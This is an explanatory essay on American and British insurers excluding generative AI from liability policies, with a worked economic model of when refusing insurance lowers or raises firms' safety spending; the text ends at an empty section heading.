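# When refusing to insure a technology reduces safety effort

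## What does it mean to refuse to insure a technology?

Liability insurance pays what a policyholder owes to other people it has harmed. Most sizeable businesses buy it, and many of their customers will not deal with a supplier that lacks it. Insurers write these policies for risks they know, so when a new technology begins to injure people or damage property, they have to decide whether to keep covering the losses it causes. Sometimes they refuse, and add wording that excludes every loss connected with the technology. Insurers did this with nuclear accidents in the twentieth century. Since January 2026, many American insurers have been securing the right to do the same with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Whether such a refusal makes businesses more or less careful depends on details of how insurance works.

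### How a liability policy works

Suppose a restaurant group pays an insurer $40,000 a year, the premium, for liability cover. The policy has a limit of $2 million, the most the insurer will pay, and a deductible of $10,000, the part of each claim that the group pays itself. If a diner breaks a hip on a wet floor and wins $300,000, the group pays $10,000 and the insurer pays $290,000. If a kitchen fire spreads next door and the neighbors win $3 million, the insurer pays $2 million and the group pays the rest.

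The policy also contains exclusions, which are classes of loss that the insurer will not pay for. An exclusion is harsher than a low limit because it leaves the policyholder to pay the whole loss, and often the legal costs as well. Most business policies run for a year. At renewal, the insurer can change the premium or attach an endorsement, a page that alters the standard wording. Insurers usually add new exclusions through these endorsements.

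Now suppose the group could lay non-slip flooring for $4,000 a year, which would prevent injuries costing $7,000 a year on average. Without insurance, the group would lay the flooring and save $3,000 a year on average. But if it has insurance and its premium stays at $40,000 whatever its floors are like, it would spend $4,000 and, deductibles aside, save nothing, because the insurer would have paid for the injuries. It may well keep the old floor. Economists use the term moral hazard for this reduction in care when someone else pays for the loss.

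The main remedy is risk-based pricing, in which the insurer bases each customer's premium on that customer's expected losses, so safer customers pay less. If the insurer inspects the new floor and takes $7,000 off the premium, the group is $3,000 ahead again and has the same reason to lay the floor as it had without insurance. If the insurer takes off only $2,000, the floor costs the group more than it saves. Car insurers also price by risk, using the driver's history and the car's safety features. When insurers base premiums on the customer's own past losses, they call it experience rating.

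A business can also self-insure, which means planning for a risk and setting aside its own money to cover it. A chain of two hundred restaurants might stop buying cover for slips and falls and put money aside each year to pay injured diners. Better floors then save the chain money by reducing payouts. Some companies self-insure through a captive, an insurance company that they own. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes growing interest in captives for AI losses that commercial insurers will not cover. A company whose policy excludes a risk, and which puts nothing aside for it, is uninsured.

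### Four responses to a new risk

Most insurers at first do nothing about a new technology. Their policies neither mention nor exclude it, so they end up paying for the losses it causes, an arrangement known as silent cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how general liability, professional and cyber policies absorbed AI losses in this way, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". The insurer has usually neither asked about the technology nor charged for it, so a company that tests its AI system thoroughly pays the same premium as one that does not, at least until claims arrive and experience rating adjusts the premiums.

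The insurer can instead name the risk and charge for it, which is called affirmative cover. For example, the German reinsurer Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. But an insurer can name a risk without basing the price on how careful each customer is. Testudo, a start-up that sells liability cover for generative AI, planned to do without lengthy audits when it was preparing its policy, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", a trade association of American insurance agents. Doing without these audits makes the policy easier to buy but gives the insurer less information for deciding who deserves a discount.

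A third option is conditional refusal, in which the insurer declines a customer until the customer meets stated safety requirements. At a meeting of London insurers in April 2026, the lawyer Jonathan Hopkins gave examples of questions that an insurer might ask applicants (Hopkins 2026, *AI and Policy Wordings*). They cover who checks the system's output, what qualifications those people have, how users are trained and how the company protects the system from attack. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, argues that insurers should make full cover depend on answers of this kind, as they already do for cyber insurance. Conditional refusal gives a company a strong insurance incentive to reach the required standard but none to exceed it.

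Last, the insurer can exclude the technology altogether. A blanket exclusion removes cover for every loss linked to the technology, whatever tests or audits show about how safely the customer uses it. This fourth response might reduce safety effort, meaning the money a firm spends or the delay it accepts to make accidents rarer or smaller. Unlike a refusal that lasts only until the customer fixes a fault, a blanket exclusion gives the customer no reason to fix it.

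### The AI exclusions

Most American businesses carry a commercial general liability (CGL) policy, and most insurers base theirs on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Jones Day (2026) points out that insurers rely on ISO's wording so heavily that even an optional form matters. Insurers had asked Verisk for a way to handle generative AI, and three new endorsements took effect in January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 reprints them in full.

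| Endorsement | Cover it changes | What it removes, when the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" is an insurance term for harms such as defamation and invasion of privacy. "Products and completed operations" coverage pays for harm that a product causes after it is sold, or that work causes after it is finished.

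All three endorsements define generative AI as any machine-learning system that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses", including but not limited to text, images, audio, video and code. "Responses" is broad enough that a lawyer could argue it covers the output of a camera system that passes or fails parts on a production line. The definition also does not distinguish between a tool that a company built and one that it rents from a vendor. The harm need only "arise out of" generative AI, so a building contractor who used AI for a single estimate might find a later claim on that job excluded. Courts may read the words more narrowly than insurers hope, but Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles coverage disputes, told the trade publication Claims Journal that no leading case yet shows how they will. None of the endorsements makes an exception for a careful user.

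Some insurers have gone further in other kinds of policy. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote what the trade calls an "absolute" exclusion for three of them: directors' and officers' cover, which protects managers when shareholders or regulators pursue them; errors and omissions cover, for faulty professional work; and fiduciary cover, for people who manage benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its central phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The specimen that Hopkins showed in London opens with the same words and fills two slides. It excludes claims over products that incorporate AI, promises made by a chatbot, what a company told investors about AI, and failure to notice that someone else's content came from an AI system. Lathrop GPM, McMullin's firm, notes that these clauses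 apply to every kind of AI, whereas the ISO endorsements apply only to generative AI.

One item in the specimen bears directly on safety, excluding claims that arise from a company's "inadequate or deficient policies, practices, procedures, or training relating to Artificial Intelligence". On its own, this item might work as a crude condition that limits cover to companies with good training. But it is part of an absolute exclusion, so even a company with excellent training loses its cover.

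### How far they have spread

The best count of generative AI exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that reviewed the forms insurers had filed with state regulators. It found 4,078 records of exclusions by July 31, 2026, across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in the middle of 2025 (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Of these, 2,369 were in force. New filings peaked at 413 in February 2026.

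These records count filings, which are easily mistaken for changes to policies. The evidence in Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) does not support its title, because the article's figure is the same 2,369 records. A record in force means that an insurer may attach the exclusion in that state. An insurer that files one form in thirty states presumably adds thirty records without changing any policy. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which an underwriter may use only on riskier accounts or never. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO endorsements, told Claims Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Rosanes's *Most carriers are silent on AI* (2026) found that most insurers were still silent in September 2026. The number of businesses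 that have lost cover is therefore unknown, and could be much smaller than the filings suggest.

The filings do show that insurers want the option to exclude AI. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers, including some of the largest, that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. However, the data firm Insuraviews found that seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings from January 1 to April 21. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of the underlying policy. The insurers most exposed to very large claims seem to have moved first.

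State regulators have put up little resistance. They approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to reporting by The Information summarized in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews reports an approval rate of about 41%, but a rejection rate below 1%. The approval rates probably differ because many filings in Insuraviews's wider set were still awaiting a decision.

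Some British insurers are replacing silence about AI with affirmative wording, while American carriers remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* (October 2026). CFC, a London specialist, put affirmative AI wording into six of its main products in June 2026 and into its media policy on July 30. Under the media wording, a defamation or copyright claim remains covered when AI helped to make the content, as Recamara explains in *CFC extends affirmative AI cover to media policy, completing wider portfolio rollout* (2026). In September, Beazley, another London insurer, added two AI provisions to its cyber policies. One concerns allegations that a company's use of AI broke regulations, and the other concerns income lost when a company has to shut down an AI system that is performing badly, as Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover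 for AI failures* (2026) reports.

The contrast is real, but the American and British wordings mostly apply to different kinds of policy. The American endorsements mostly change general liability policies, which pay when someone is hurt or property is damaged. The British wording is mainly in cyber, media and professional policies, where the typical loss is financial. London lawyers also circulate absolute exclusions, as Hopkins's slides show, and US companies can buy affirmative cover from specialists, though CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Wording like CFC's determines whether the policy pays, but does not by itself make the premium depend on how carefully the customer uses AI.

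A blanket exclusion may also work like a conditional refusal in practice. If an underwriter attaches the exclusion only to customers who cannot explain their AI systems, and tells them why, those customers have a way to get their cover back. Insuraviews expects the market to split over 2026 and 2027, with some insurers keeping blanket exclusions and others restoring cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an auditor can check.

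### Why insurers exclude AI

Insurers have serious reasons to refuse to cover AI, the first being that they have little loss history. They price car insurance using decades of accident records, and nothing comparable exists for AI. The early signs are discouraging. Lawsuits in the United States over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, which sells AI cover and so gains from alarm. AIG told regulators in Illinois that it expected claims to increase. Still, missing data is a weaker reason to refuse than it sounds, because an insurer that is unsure of a risk can charge more or set a low limit, as specialist insurers now do.

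Correlation is harder to get around. Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen independently, so that in any year the many customers without a fire pay for the few who have one. AI can cause many losses at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that lets through a whole production run of defective goods, turning what would have been one faulty unit into thousands of identical claims. The same can happen across companies that all rent their AI from one supplier. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could bear a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, as reported in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Policy limits only partly help, because they cap the size of each claim but not the number that arrive together. A customer's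 own care may not help much either if the fault lies in a model it did not build.

CSIS treats insurers' lack of information as the most fundamental problem. Insurers do not know which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safety controls they describe exist, so they cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. The boundaries of the risk are also uncertain. A commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance asks whether a policyholder can know which of its automated systems meet a policy's definition of AI, and whether the insurer knows.

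Lam also defends exclusions in general. An insurer takes on a risk in return for a premium, and if it cannot exclude the part it is unable to price, it may "just walk away" from the customer entirely. A restaurant group with an AI exclusion still has cover for its floors. Lam's point is fair for the rest of the policy, but it leaves open what happens to the excluded part.

### More reason to be careful, or less?

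When an insurer excludes AI from a company's policy, the company pays for its own AI accidents. Economists usually expect it to take more care as a result. The opposing argument is that the exclusion also removes an incentive to be safe, because the company loses a premium that would have fallen as it became safer.

The strength of that argument depends on what the exclusion replaces. Replacing silent cover with an exclusion removes little reward for using AI safely, because silent cover offered little to begin with. More is lost if the insurer would otherwise have offered cover priced according to the customer's safety, but insurers say they cannot yet set such prices with any confidence.

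Refusing to insure a technology doesn't necessarily reduce care, even compared with well-priced insurance. In the restaurant example, a better floor was worth $7,000 a year to both the uninsured group and the group with an accurate premium, so they had the same incentive. Exclusion reduces care only if the uninsured company counts less than the full $7,000 when it decides about the floor, and the insurer's discount is closer to the true figure than the amount the company counts.

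## When does an uninsured firm take less care than an insured one?

An uninsured company may undervalue safety because it could never pay for its worst accidents. Suppose the restaurant group owns only $500,000. If its kitchen fire does $3 million of damage next door, the neighbors can collect $500,000 and the group goes bankrupt, just as it would after a $500,000 fire. The group has no financial reason to worry about the other $2.5 million. An insurer that has promised to pay up to $2 million does have a reason to worry about damage above $500,000, and it can give the group one through the premium. Economists worked out most of the consequences between 1972 and 2005, and one short model can show the main results.

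### Insurance and prevention

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker set out the basic theory in 1972. They considered a person who can spend money to make a loss less likely. Insurance affects that spending in two opposite ways, according to a summary of their paper on the blog Healthcare Economist. Moral hazard discourages it, but it is encouraged if the premium falls as the person spends more on prevention. Only moral hazard remains when the insurer cannot see the prevention. If the insurer can see it and sets the premium accordingly, insurance and prevention can be complements, so that insured people take more care than uninsured people.

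In 2012, Ehrlich and Yong Yin doubted that typical health insurance encourages prevention, because insurers set its premiums for a whole community and so have little means of rewarding individuals for prevention (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*).

Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, divided the problem the same way, treating insurers that observe care separately from insurers that do not. An insurer that observes care can require it in the policy or base the premium on it. But much of the care customers take goes unobserved. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, point out that a car insurance policy cannot specify how closely the driver watches the road. Insurers respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer. A deductible is the best way to do this if care affects only how often accidents happen,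 not how bad they are.

Insurers can also learn from claims, but Parra and Winter show that a clean record lowers later premiums only when it reveals something lasting about the customer. If an insurer knows that its customers differ only in unseen effort, one good year doesn't help it predict the next, so it has no reason to reward that year. Experience rating therefore works best when customers differ in durable ways, such as the quality of their management.

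### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

These papers explain how insurance might preserve care, but a firm that pays for all its own accidents already has the right incentive. Insurance can improve on that only if the uninsured firm lacks this incentive. The best-known reason it might, from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), is that the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay in full for the harm it may cause. A firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident like a $30,000 one, because it can lose only $30,000 either way. It therefore takes too little care, and the fewer assets it has, the less care it takes. Studies of polluting industries suggest that thinly capitalized firms do behave this way.

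A profitable firm with few physical assets may still have a lot to lose, because bankruptcy would cost its owners their future profits. For this reason, Boyd and Kunreuther (1995) include expected future revenues in the value of the firm in *Retroactive Liability and Future Risk*, a paper on leaking fuel tanks. They also show that debts for past pollution weaken the incentive to prevent future pollution, because money already owed to earlier victims can't be used to compensate later ones.

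Firms can deliberately reduce the assets they could lose in a lawsuit, for example by putting a dangerous activity into a separate company. According to *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002), if the legal costs of both sides would exceed what the firm owns, victims have no reason to sue and the firm has no reason to take any care.

### A model of care with and without insurance

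Suppose a firm spends x a year on safety. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as the firm spends more, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm L, and under strict liability the firm must pay for it however careful it was. The firm has assets A and is risk-neutral, meaning it minimizes its average costs and would pay nothing extra for certainty.

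Let S be the amount that the firm has at stake in an accident. Its expected cost is x + p(x)·S, and it keeps adding to safety until the last dollar spent saves it exactly one dollar:

−p′(x)·S = 1

Here −p′(x) is how much one more dollar of spending reduces the probability of an accident. The firm spends more when it has more at stake. The best level of spending for society is what the firm would choose if S equaled L, because somebody bears the whole harm whether or not the firm pays.

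An uninsured firm can lose no more than it owns, so its stake is the smaller of its assets and the harm:

S = min(A, L)

Now suppose a policy pays q after an accident and the firm pays the remaining r itself. The firm's stake then depends on how closely its premium follows its own risk. Premium sensitivity, written θ, is the share of a change in true risk that shows up in the premium. It is 0 if the premium ignores the firm's behavior and 1 if the premium follows it perfectly. One way to picture this is a premium of

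q·[θ·p(x) + (1 − θ)·p̄]

where p̄ is the average accident probability among similar customers. The price is fair, in the sense that the insurer breaks even on the group, but the firm's own spending changes only the first part. The firm's stake is therefore

S = θq + r

With full cover, q equals L and r is zero, so the stake is θL. An exclusion replaces θL with min(A, L). It lowers care exactly when

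θ > min(A, L)/L

For a firm that could pay for the whole accident, the right-hand side is 1. Since θ can't exceed 1 when the price is fair, a solvent, well-informed, risk-neutral firm never becomes less careful when it loses its cover, and it becomes more careful if its premium didn't fully reflect changes in its risk. For a firm whose assets would cover 40% of the harm it might cause, the break-even value of θ is 0.4. An exclusion makes this firm less careful if its premium reflected more than 40% of any change in its risk, and more careful if its premium reflected less.

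Suppose, for illustration, that the harm is $100 million and the annual probability of an accident is p(x) = 0.05e^(−x), with x in millions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing has a 5% chance of an accident each year, and each additional $1 million cuts the chance by about 63%. Because −p′(x) equals p(x) in this formula, the firm spends until p = 1/S, with S also in millions. A firm with $20 million or less at stake therefore spends nothing.

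| Firm | At stake | Yearly safety spending | Yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent and uninsured, or fully insured with θ = 1 | $100m | $1.61m | 1% |
| Fully insured, θ = 0.7 | $70m | $1.25m | 1.43% |
| Assets of $40m, uninsured | $40m | $0.69m | 2.5% |
| Fully insured, θ = 0.2 | $20m | nothing | 5% |

If the $40 million firm has a policy with θ = 0.7 and its insurer excludes the risk, the chance of an accident rises from 1.43% to 2.5%. If θ is only 0.2, the same exclusion lowers the chance from 5% to 2.5%. Under strict liability, the effect of refusing to insure this firm therefore depends on how well the insurer priced the risk before excluding it.

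### Deductibles, limits and misjudged risks

Full cover is the least favorable case for insurance, because the firm's only incentive comes through the premium. Suppose the policy instead has a $20 million deductible. The firm's stake is then $(20 + 80θ) million, which equals the uninsured stake of $40 million when θ is 0.25. The deductible lowers the break-even θ from 0.4 to 0.25, and a $30 million deductible would lower it to 0.14. Insurers with only a rough idea of each customer's risk can induce more care than no insurance would if they make the customer keep a large enough part of the loss.

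A low policy limit has a similar effect. Suppose the policy pays only the first $50 million of the $100 million harm. The $40 million firm still owes the other $50 million, so an accident bankrupts it with or without the policy. The insurance therefore barely protects the firm and barely reduces its incentive to take care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, identified the one way cover still weakens care here, which is that the firm has already paid the premium and so has slightly less left to lose. At a fair price the premium is about $1.25 million, and the break-even θ falls to about 0.025. Even at θ = 0.2, the firm with this policy has a 2.04% chance of an accident, compared with 2.5% uninsured and 5% with full cover at the same θ.

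The model has so far assumed that the firm knows its own risk. Suppose that it perceives only a share m of the expected loss it faces. The insured firm can read its premium on a quote, but the uninsured firm has to rely on its own estimate, so its stake in practice is m·min(A, L). With full cover, the break-even value of θ becomes

m·min(A, L)/L

A solvent firm can now become less careful if it loses its insurance. If it perceives 60% of its risk, it acts as if it had $60 million at stake and runs a 1.67% chance of an accident, compared with 1.43% if it were insured at θ = 0.7. For a $40 million firm that perceives half its risk, the break-even value of θ is only 0.2.

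The same adjustment can represent reasons besides overconfidence for discounting a loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several, including the hope of a government bailout and managers' attention to short-term profits. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurers reduce harm only where such distortions already exist and where the insurers' own efforts outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. In the model, the distortions lower the uninsured firm's stake and the insurers' efforts raise θ. However, m is much harder to measure than assets, and it is easy to explain any result by choosing a convenient m afterwards.

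### Precautions that insurers see and precautions they miss

θ can differ across a firm's precautions, because insurers see some more easily than others. Shavell's 1986 paper uses the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that could cause $1 billion of harm with a nuclear plant. An insurer can easily check whether the plant has a particular safety device, but has more trouble judging how well the utility trains its operators. In the model, the utility's break-even value is 0.2, and θ may be far above that for the device and below it for the training. An exclusion could then lead the utility to buy fewer devices and train its staff better. Measuring only the devices, or only the training, would give a misleading picture of the overall effect.

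The model also covers only spending that makes accidents rarer, not spending that makes them less harmful (loss reduction). Suppose an emergency shutdown system costs $200,000 a year and would halve an accident's harm from $100 million to $50 million. If the chance of an accident is 2.5% a year, the system prevents $1.25 million of expected harm a year. The uninsured $40 million firm gains nothing from it, because it would lose all $40 million in an accident either way. A fully insured firm with θ of only 0.2 would save $250,000 a year on its premium and buy the system. When loss reduction still leaves the harm above what the firm owns, the break-even value of θ is zero, so any reward from an insurer gives the firm more reason to spend than it would have uninsured.

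Ehrlich and Yin reached the opposite conclusion about loss reduction, which they described as always a substitute for insurance. They studied people who insure against their own losses. Someone who would bear the whole loss has good reason to limit it when uninsured, and less reason when an insurer will pay. A judgment-proof firm lacks that reason even when uninsured, because the part of the harm it could prevent would fall on other people.

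### Testing the assumptions

Real premiums are higher than expected losses because insurers have expenses and want a profit. Economists call the difference a loading. A flat loading doesn't affect care, since the firm pays it however safe it is, but a loading charged as a percentage of expected losses increases the reward for care. A 30% loading lowers the $40 million firm's break-even θ from 0.4 to 0.31. The rule about solvent firms also no longer holds, because their break-even value falls from 1 to 0.77. With θ = 1 and this loading, an insured solvent firm would have $130 million at stake and run a 0.77% chance of an accident, which would rise to 1% if it lost its cover. That increase would matter little to society unless the loading reflected real costs of accidents, such as the work of handling claims. A risk-neutral firm that could pay its own claims would also have dropped such expensive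 cover already, if it were free to.

A more fundamental objection concerns the claim that poor firms take too little care. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when care costs money, a firm that might go bankrupt may take too little care or too much. Miceli and Segerson explain why. A dollar spent on safety is a dollar that victims cannot collect later. If the firm expects to lose everything in an accident, it would have lost that dollar anyway with probability p, so the dollar's real cost to the firm is only 1 − p. Its condition for spending becomes

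−p′(x)·(A − x) = 1 − p(x)

When safety spending comes out of the assets a firm would lose in an accident, the firm has less to gain from preventing one. Its effective cost of care is also lower, because it would have lost that money anyway if an accident happened. This subsidy can be large when accidents are likely. A firm with a 30% chance of an accident pays an effective 70 cents for each dollar of care.

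The subsidy has little effect when accidents are rare. The $40 million firm would spend $0.70 million instead of $0.69 million, lowering the chance of an accident from 2.5% to 2.48%. In the example, only firms with assets between about $100.6 million and $101.6 million take excessive care, and they overspend by at most about $10,000. Shavell also notes in the 2005 paper that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* adds that excessive care never arises when precautions only reduce the size of the harm. The objection therefore applies mainly to firms that cause frequent accidents they cannot pay for.

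Strict liability is a more important assumption. Under the alternative, negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell showed in 1986 that negligence keeps poorer firms careful, because a firm that meets the standard avoids liability entirely, whereas under strict liability more care only makes it less likely. Suppose courts require the best level of spending in the example, $1.61 million. The uninsured $40 million firm would meet that standard, because falling short would bring its total expected cost to $1.69 million. The chance of an accident would then be 1%, as low as with perfect insurance. Only firms with less than about $37 million would fall short.

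Where courts judge care well, then, exclusions threaten safety at far fewer firms than the strict liability version of the model implies. But courts need to know how much care to require and how much the firm took, and an insurer needs much the same information to set a premium that reflects the firm's care. With a new technology, both may lack that information. Victims may also struggle to prove negligence when the technology is unfamiliar, which would further weaken the firm's incentive to take care.

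### Deciding whether to operate at all

The number of accidents depends on how many firms take up a dangerous activity, how often they do it, and how careful they are. Economists call the first two the level of activity and the third the level of care. A driver, for example, can reduce accidents by driving less or by driving more carefully.

In an example from Shavell's 2005 paper, someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected loss is $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000 at a fair price, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. The insurance requirement makes the activity more expensive, so some people who were shifting costs onto others will give it up.

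The $40 million firm is in the same position. Without insurance, it spends $0.69 million a year on safety and expects to lose $1 million in accidents, for a total of $1.69 million. With full insurance and θ = 1, it spends $1.61 million on safety and $1 million on premiums, for a total of $2.61 million. A project worth $2 million a year before these costs therefore goes ahead only if the firm is uninsured. It shouldn't go ahead, because the uninsured firm's safety spending and the expected harm total $3.19 million.

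Even a crude premium can have this effect. With θ = 0.2 the firm would take no care, but a fair premium would be $5 million, so it would abandon the $2 million project. If its insurer now excludes the risk, the firm goes ahead and runs a 2.5% chance of an accident it would otherwise have avoided. Someone who looked only at firms that were already operating would correctly conclude that the exclusion had made them more careful, but would miss the accidents from firms that had newly started.

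An uninsured firm takes less care than an insured one only if the insured firm's premium at least rises when it takes up the activity. Under silent cover, the premium often does not rise. A firm with silent cover would go ahead with the $2 million project, take no care and run a 5% chance of an accident. An exclusion would cut that chance to 2.5%, and the firm would not take on projects worth less than $1.69 million.

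Exclusions can also discourage worthwhile activity. Suppose a family firm has $100 million and its owners are risk-averse. They value their wealth by its square root, so each extra million matters less to them than the last, and they would give up some money on average for more certainty. They are considering a project worth $3 million a year. With full insurance and θ = 1, the project costs $2.61 million, and they go ahead. Without insurance, the best they can do is spend about $2.2 million on safety, which cuts the chance of an accident to just under 0.6%. Because they would still face a small chance of losing nearly everything, they value the project and their existing wealth together the same as a certain $99.8 million. That is less than the $100 million they already have, so they turn down a worthwhile project.

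Refusing to insure this firm makes the world safer but poorer. In Shavell's 1986 model, a ban on liability insurance can affect the level of activity only in this way, because the firms that would go ahead too readily without insurance would not have bought it anyway.

### Who has this cover to lose?

An exclusion can change a firm's behavior only if the firm had cover or would have bought it, and judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else. Shavell proved that a risk-neutral firm whose assets are worth less than the harm it might cause never buys cover voluntarily, even if the price is fair and the insurer can observe care. The $40 million firm would pay an extra $0.92 million a year, mostly to protect other people.

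Risk-averse owners do sometimes buy full cover. In the example, owners who value wealth by its square root start buying it when the firm has about $52 million, roughly half the possible harm. If these firms lose their cover, they tend to become more careful, for the same reason that they wanted insurance. Let V be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the owners, on average, as the accident, including their fear of ruin. Without insurance, they spend on safety as if S were V. Full cover replaces an accident that costs them V with a premium based on L, so at a fair price it is worth buying only if V is greater than L. Owners who would buy it therefore have more at stake uninsured than under any fair premium, whatever its θ. This reasoning is approximate because it assumes that premiums and safety spending are small compared with the firm's wealth, but it holds in the example.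 A $60 million firm with these owners has a 1% chance of an accident with full insurance at θ = 1 and a 0.85% chance without insurance.

Shavell also expected a ban on liability insurance to make people who would otherwise have bought it take more care, perhaps too much. Some governments have acted on the same expectation. The Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would weaken deterrence, and some Western countries once prevented its sale.

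Refusing to insure firms makes them less careful mainly when they want cover for some reason other than protecting their own assets. Large solvent firms may buy it for the insurer's expertise in managing risk. Judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay damages in full, usually need more pressure to buy it.

The law may require insurance, as most American states do for drivers. An exclusion then has a different effect from the one in the model, because a firm that cannot get cover cannot legally operate unless the government relaxes the requirement. A customer may also insist on cover, and a supplier that loses it will lose the contract unless it can persuade the customer to do without. In both cases, refusing to insure can prevent accidents by stopping the activity, but this stops useful projects as well as harmful ones.

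A firm may also get cover as part of a policy it wants for other reasons, as with silent cover in general liability insurance. When the insurer excludes a new technology, the firm keeps the rest of its policy and can keep using the technology uninsured. Of the three arrangements, this is where an exclusion can most easily leave a judgment-proof firm operating with less care than before, but also where the premium is least likely to have rewarded care. For the exclusion to reduce care at the $40 million firm with full cover, θ would have had to be above 0.4.

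## What do insurers supply besides a price?

The break-even values of θ rest on the assumption that an insurer affects safety only through its premium. Insurers also inspect their customers, set rules for them, keep records of accidents and pay for research. A firm that loses its cover may lose this help as well, and it no longer pays a yearly premium for an accident that may never happen. Legal scholars disagree about how much all this improves safety. If the improvement is large, an exclusion can make even a solvent firm less safe.

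### Inspection and advice

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the fullest case for insurers as private safety regulators. A shorter version for the Cato Institute describes how pollution insurers send engineers to landfills to check how the operator built the site and disposes of its waste, and to tell the operator what to improve. A company knows which precautions it has taken, but it often can't tell how much each one reduces its risk. An insurer that has studied many similar companies may have a better idea.

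With good advice, a firm gets more safety from each dollar it spends. Suppose advice from an insurer's engineers makes safety spending by the solvent firm in the earlier example 25% more effective, so that p(x) = 0.05e^(−1.25x). With full insurance and θ = 1, the firm spends $1.47 million a year and has a 0.8% chance of an accident. If the insurer excludes the risk and the advice stops, the firm spends more, $1.61 million, but its chance of an accident rises to 1%. For the $40 million firm, an exclusion now makes accidents more likely when θ is above 0.32, rather than 0.4.

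This assumes that the firm can't get the same advice elsewhere. A solvent firm could hire its own engineers, so it loses most when it doesn't know it needs them, or when the insurer has learned things from claims that no consultant knows. Insurers also have a reason to limit the safety services they provide, because courts can hold them liable for those services, as Trout points out.

Car insurance offers some evidence that monitoring improves safety. In an American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. They were already safer than average, so less careful drivers might respond differently. The discount may also explain some of the improvement.

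### Standards, data and research

Some insurers make safety standards a condition of cover. Environmental insurers, for example, require customers to follow private codes stricter than the law, according to the Cato article. Property insurers also funded the first standards and certifications for electrical equipment when electricity was a new cause of fires, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

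Such standards help where the law is vague. Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care but rarely specifies which precautions that means. An insurer can list them, whereas an uninsured company has to guess what a court will later expect. Lior (2022), in *Insuring AI*, hopes that AI policies will work this way, remaining valid only while the customer meets certain safety standards. An insurer that excludes a technology entirely has no reason to write such a list.

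Insurers also share claims data through rating bureaus that the industry owns, because a small insurer sees too few accidents to learn much from its own claims. In workers' compensation, which pays employees who are hurt at work, these bureaus help insurers adjust each employer's premium to its injury record. An insurer that excludes a technology's accidents from coverage has little reason to investigate them, so the missing loss data that led insurers to exclude AI may stay missing. A low policy limit would avoid this problem. According to Trout, insurers often enter a new market with small policies and learn about the risk from the claims.

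The best-known case of shared research is crash testing. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings that buyers use and manufacturers try to improve. Drivers and manufacturers have less reason to pay for such work. A driver who buys headlights that don't dazzle people mostly protects other drivers, and a manufacturer that invents them may see its rivals copy the design. An insurer that also covers those other drivers gains more of the benefit. The industry also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout credits insurers with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but roads and medicine also improved, so the insurers' share is unclear.

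Research of this kind continues when one customer loses its cover, but it is at risk when nearly all insurers leave a field, because the insurers that have left no longer save money by making the field safer.

### A bill before the accident

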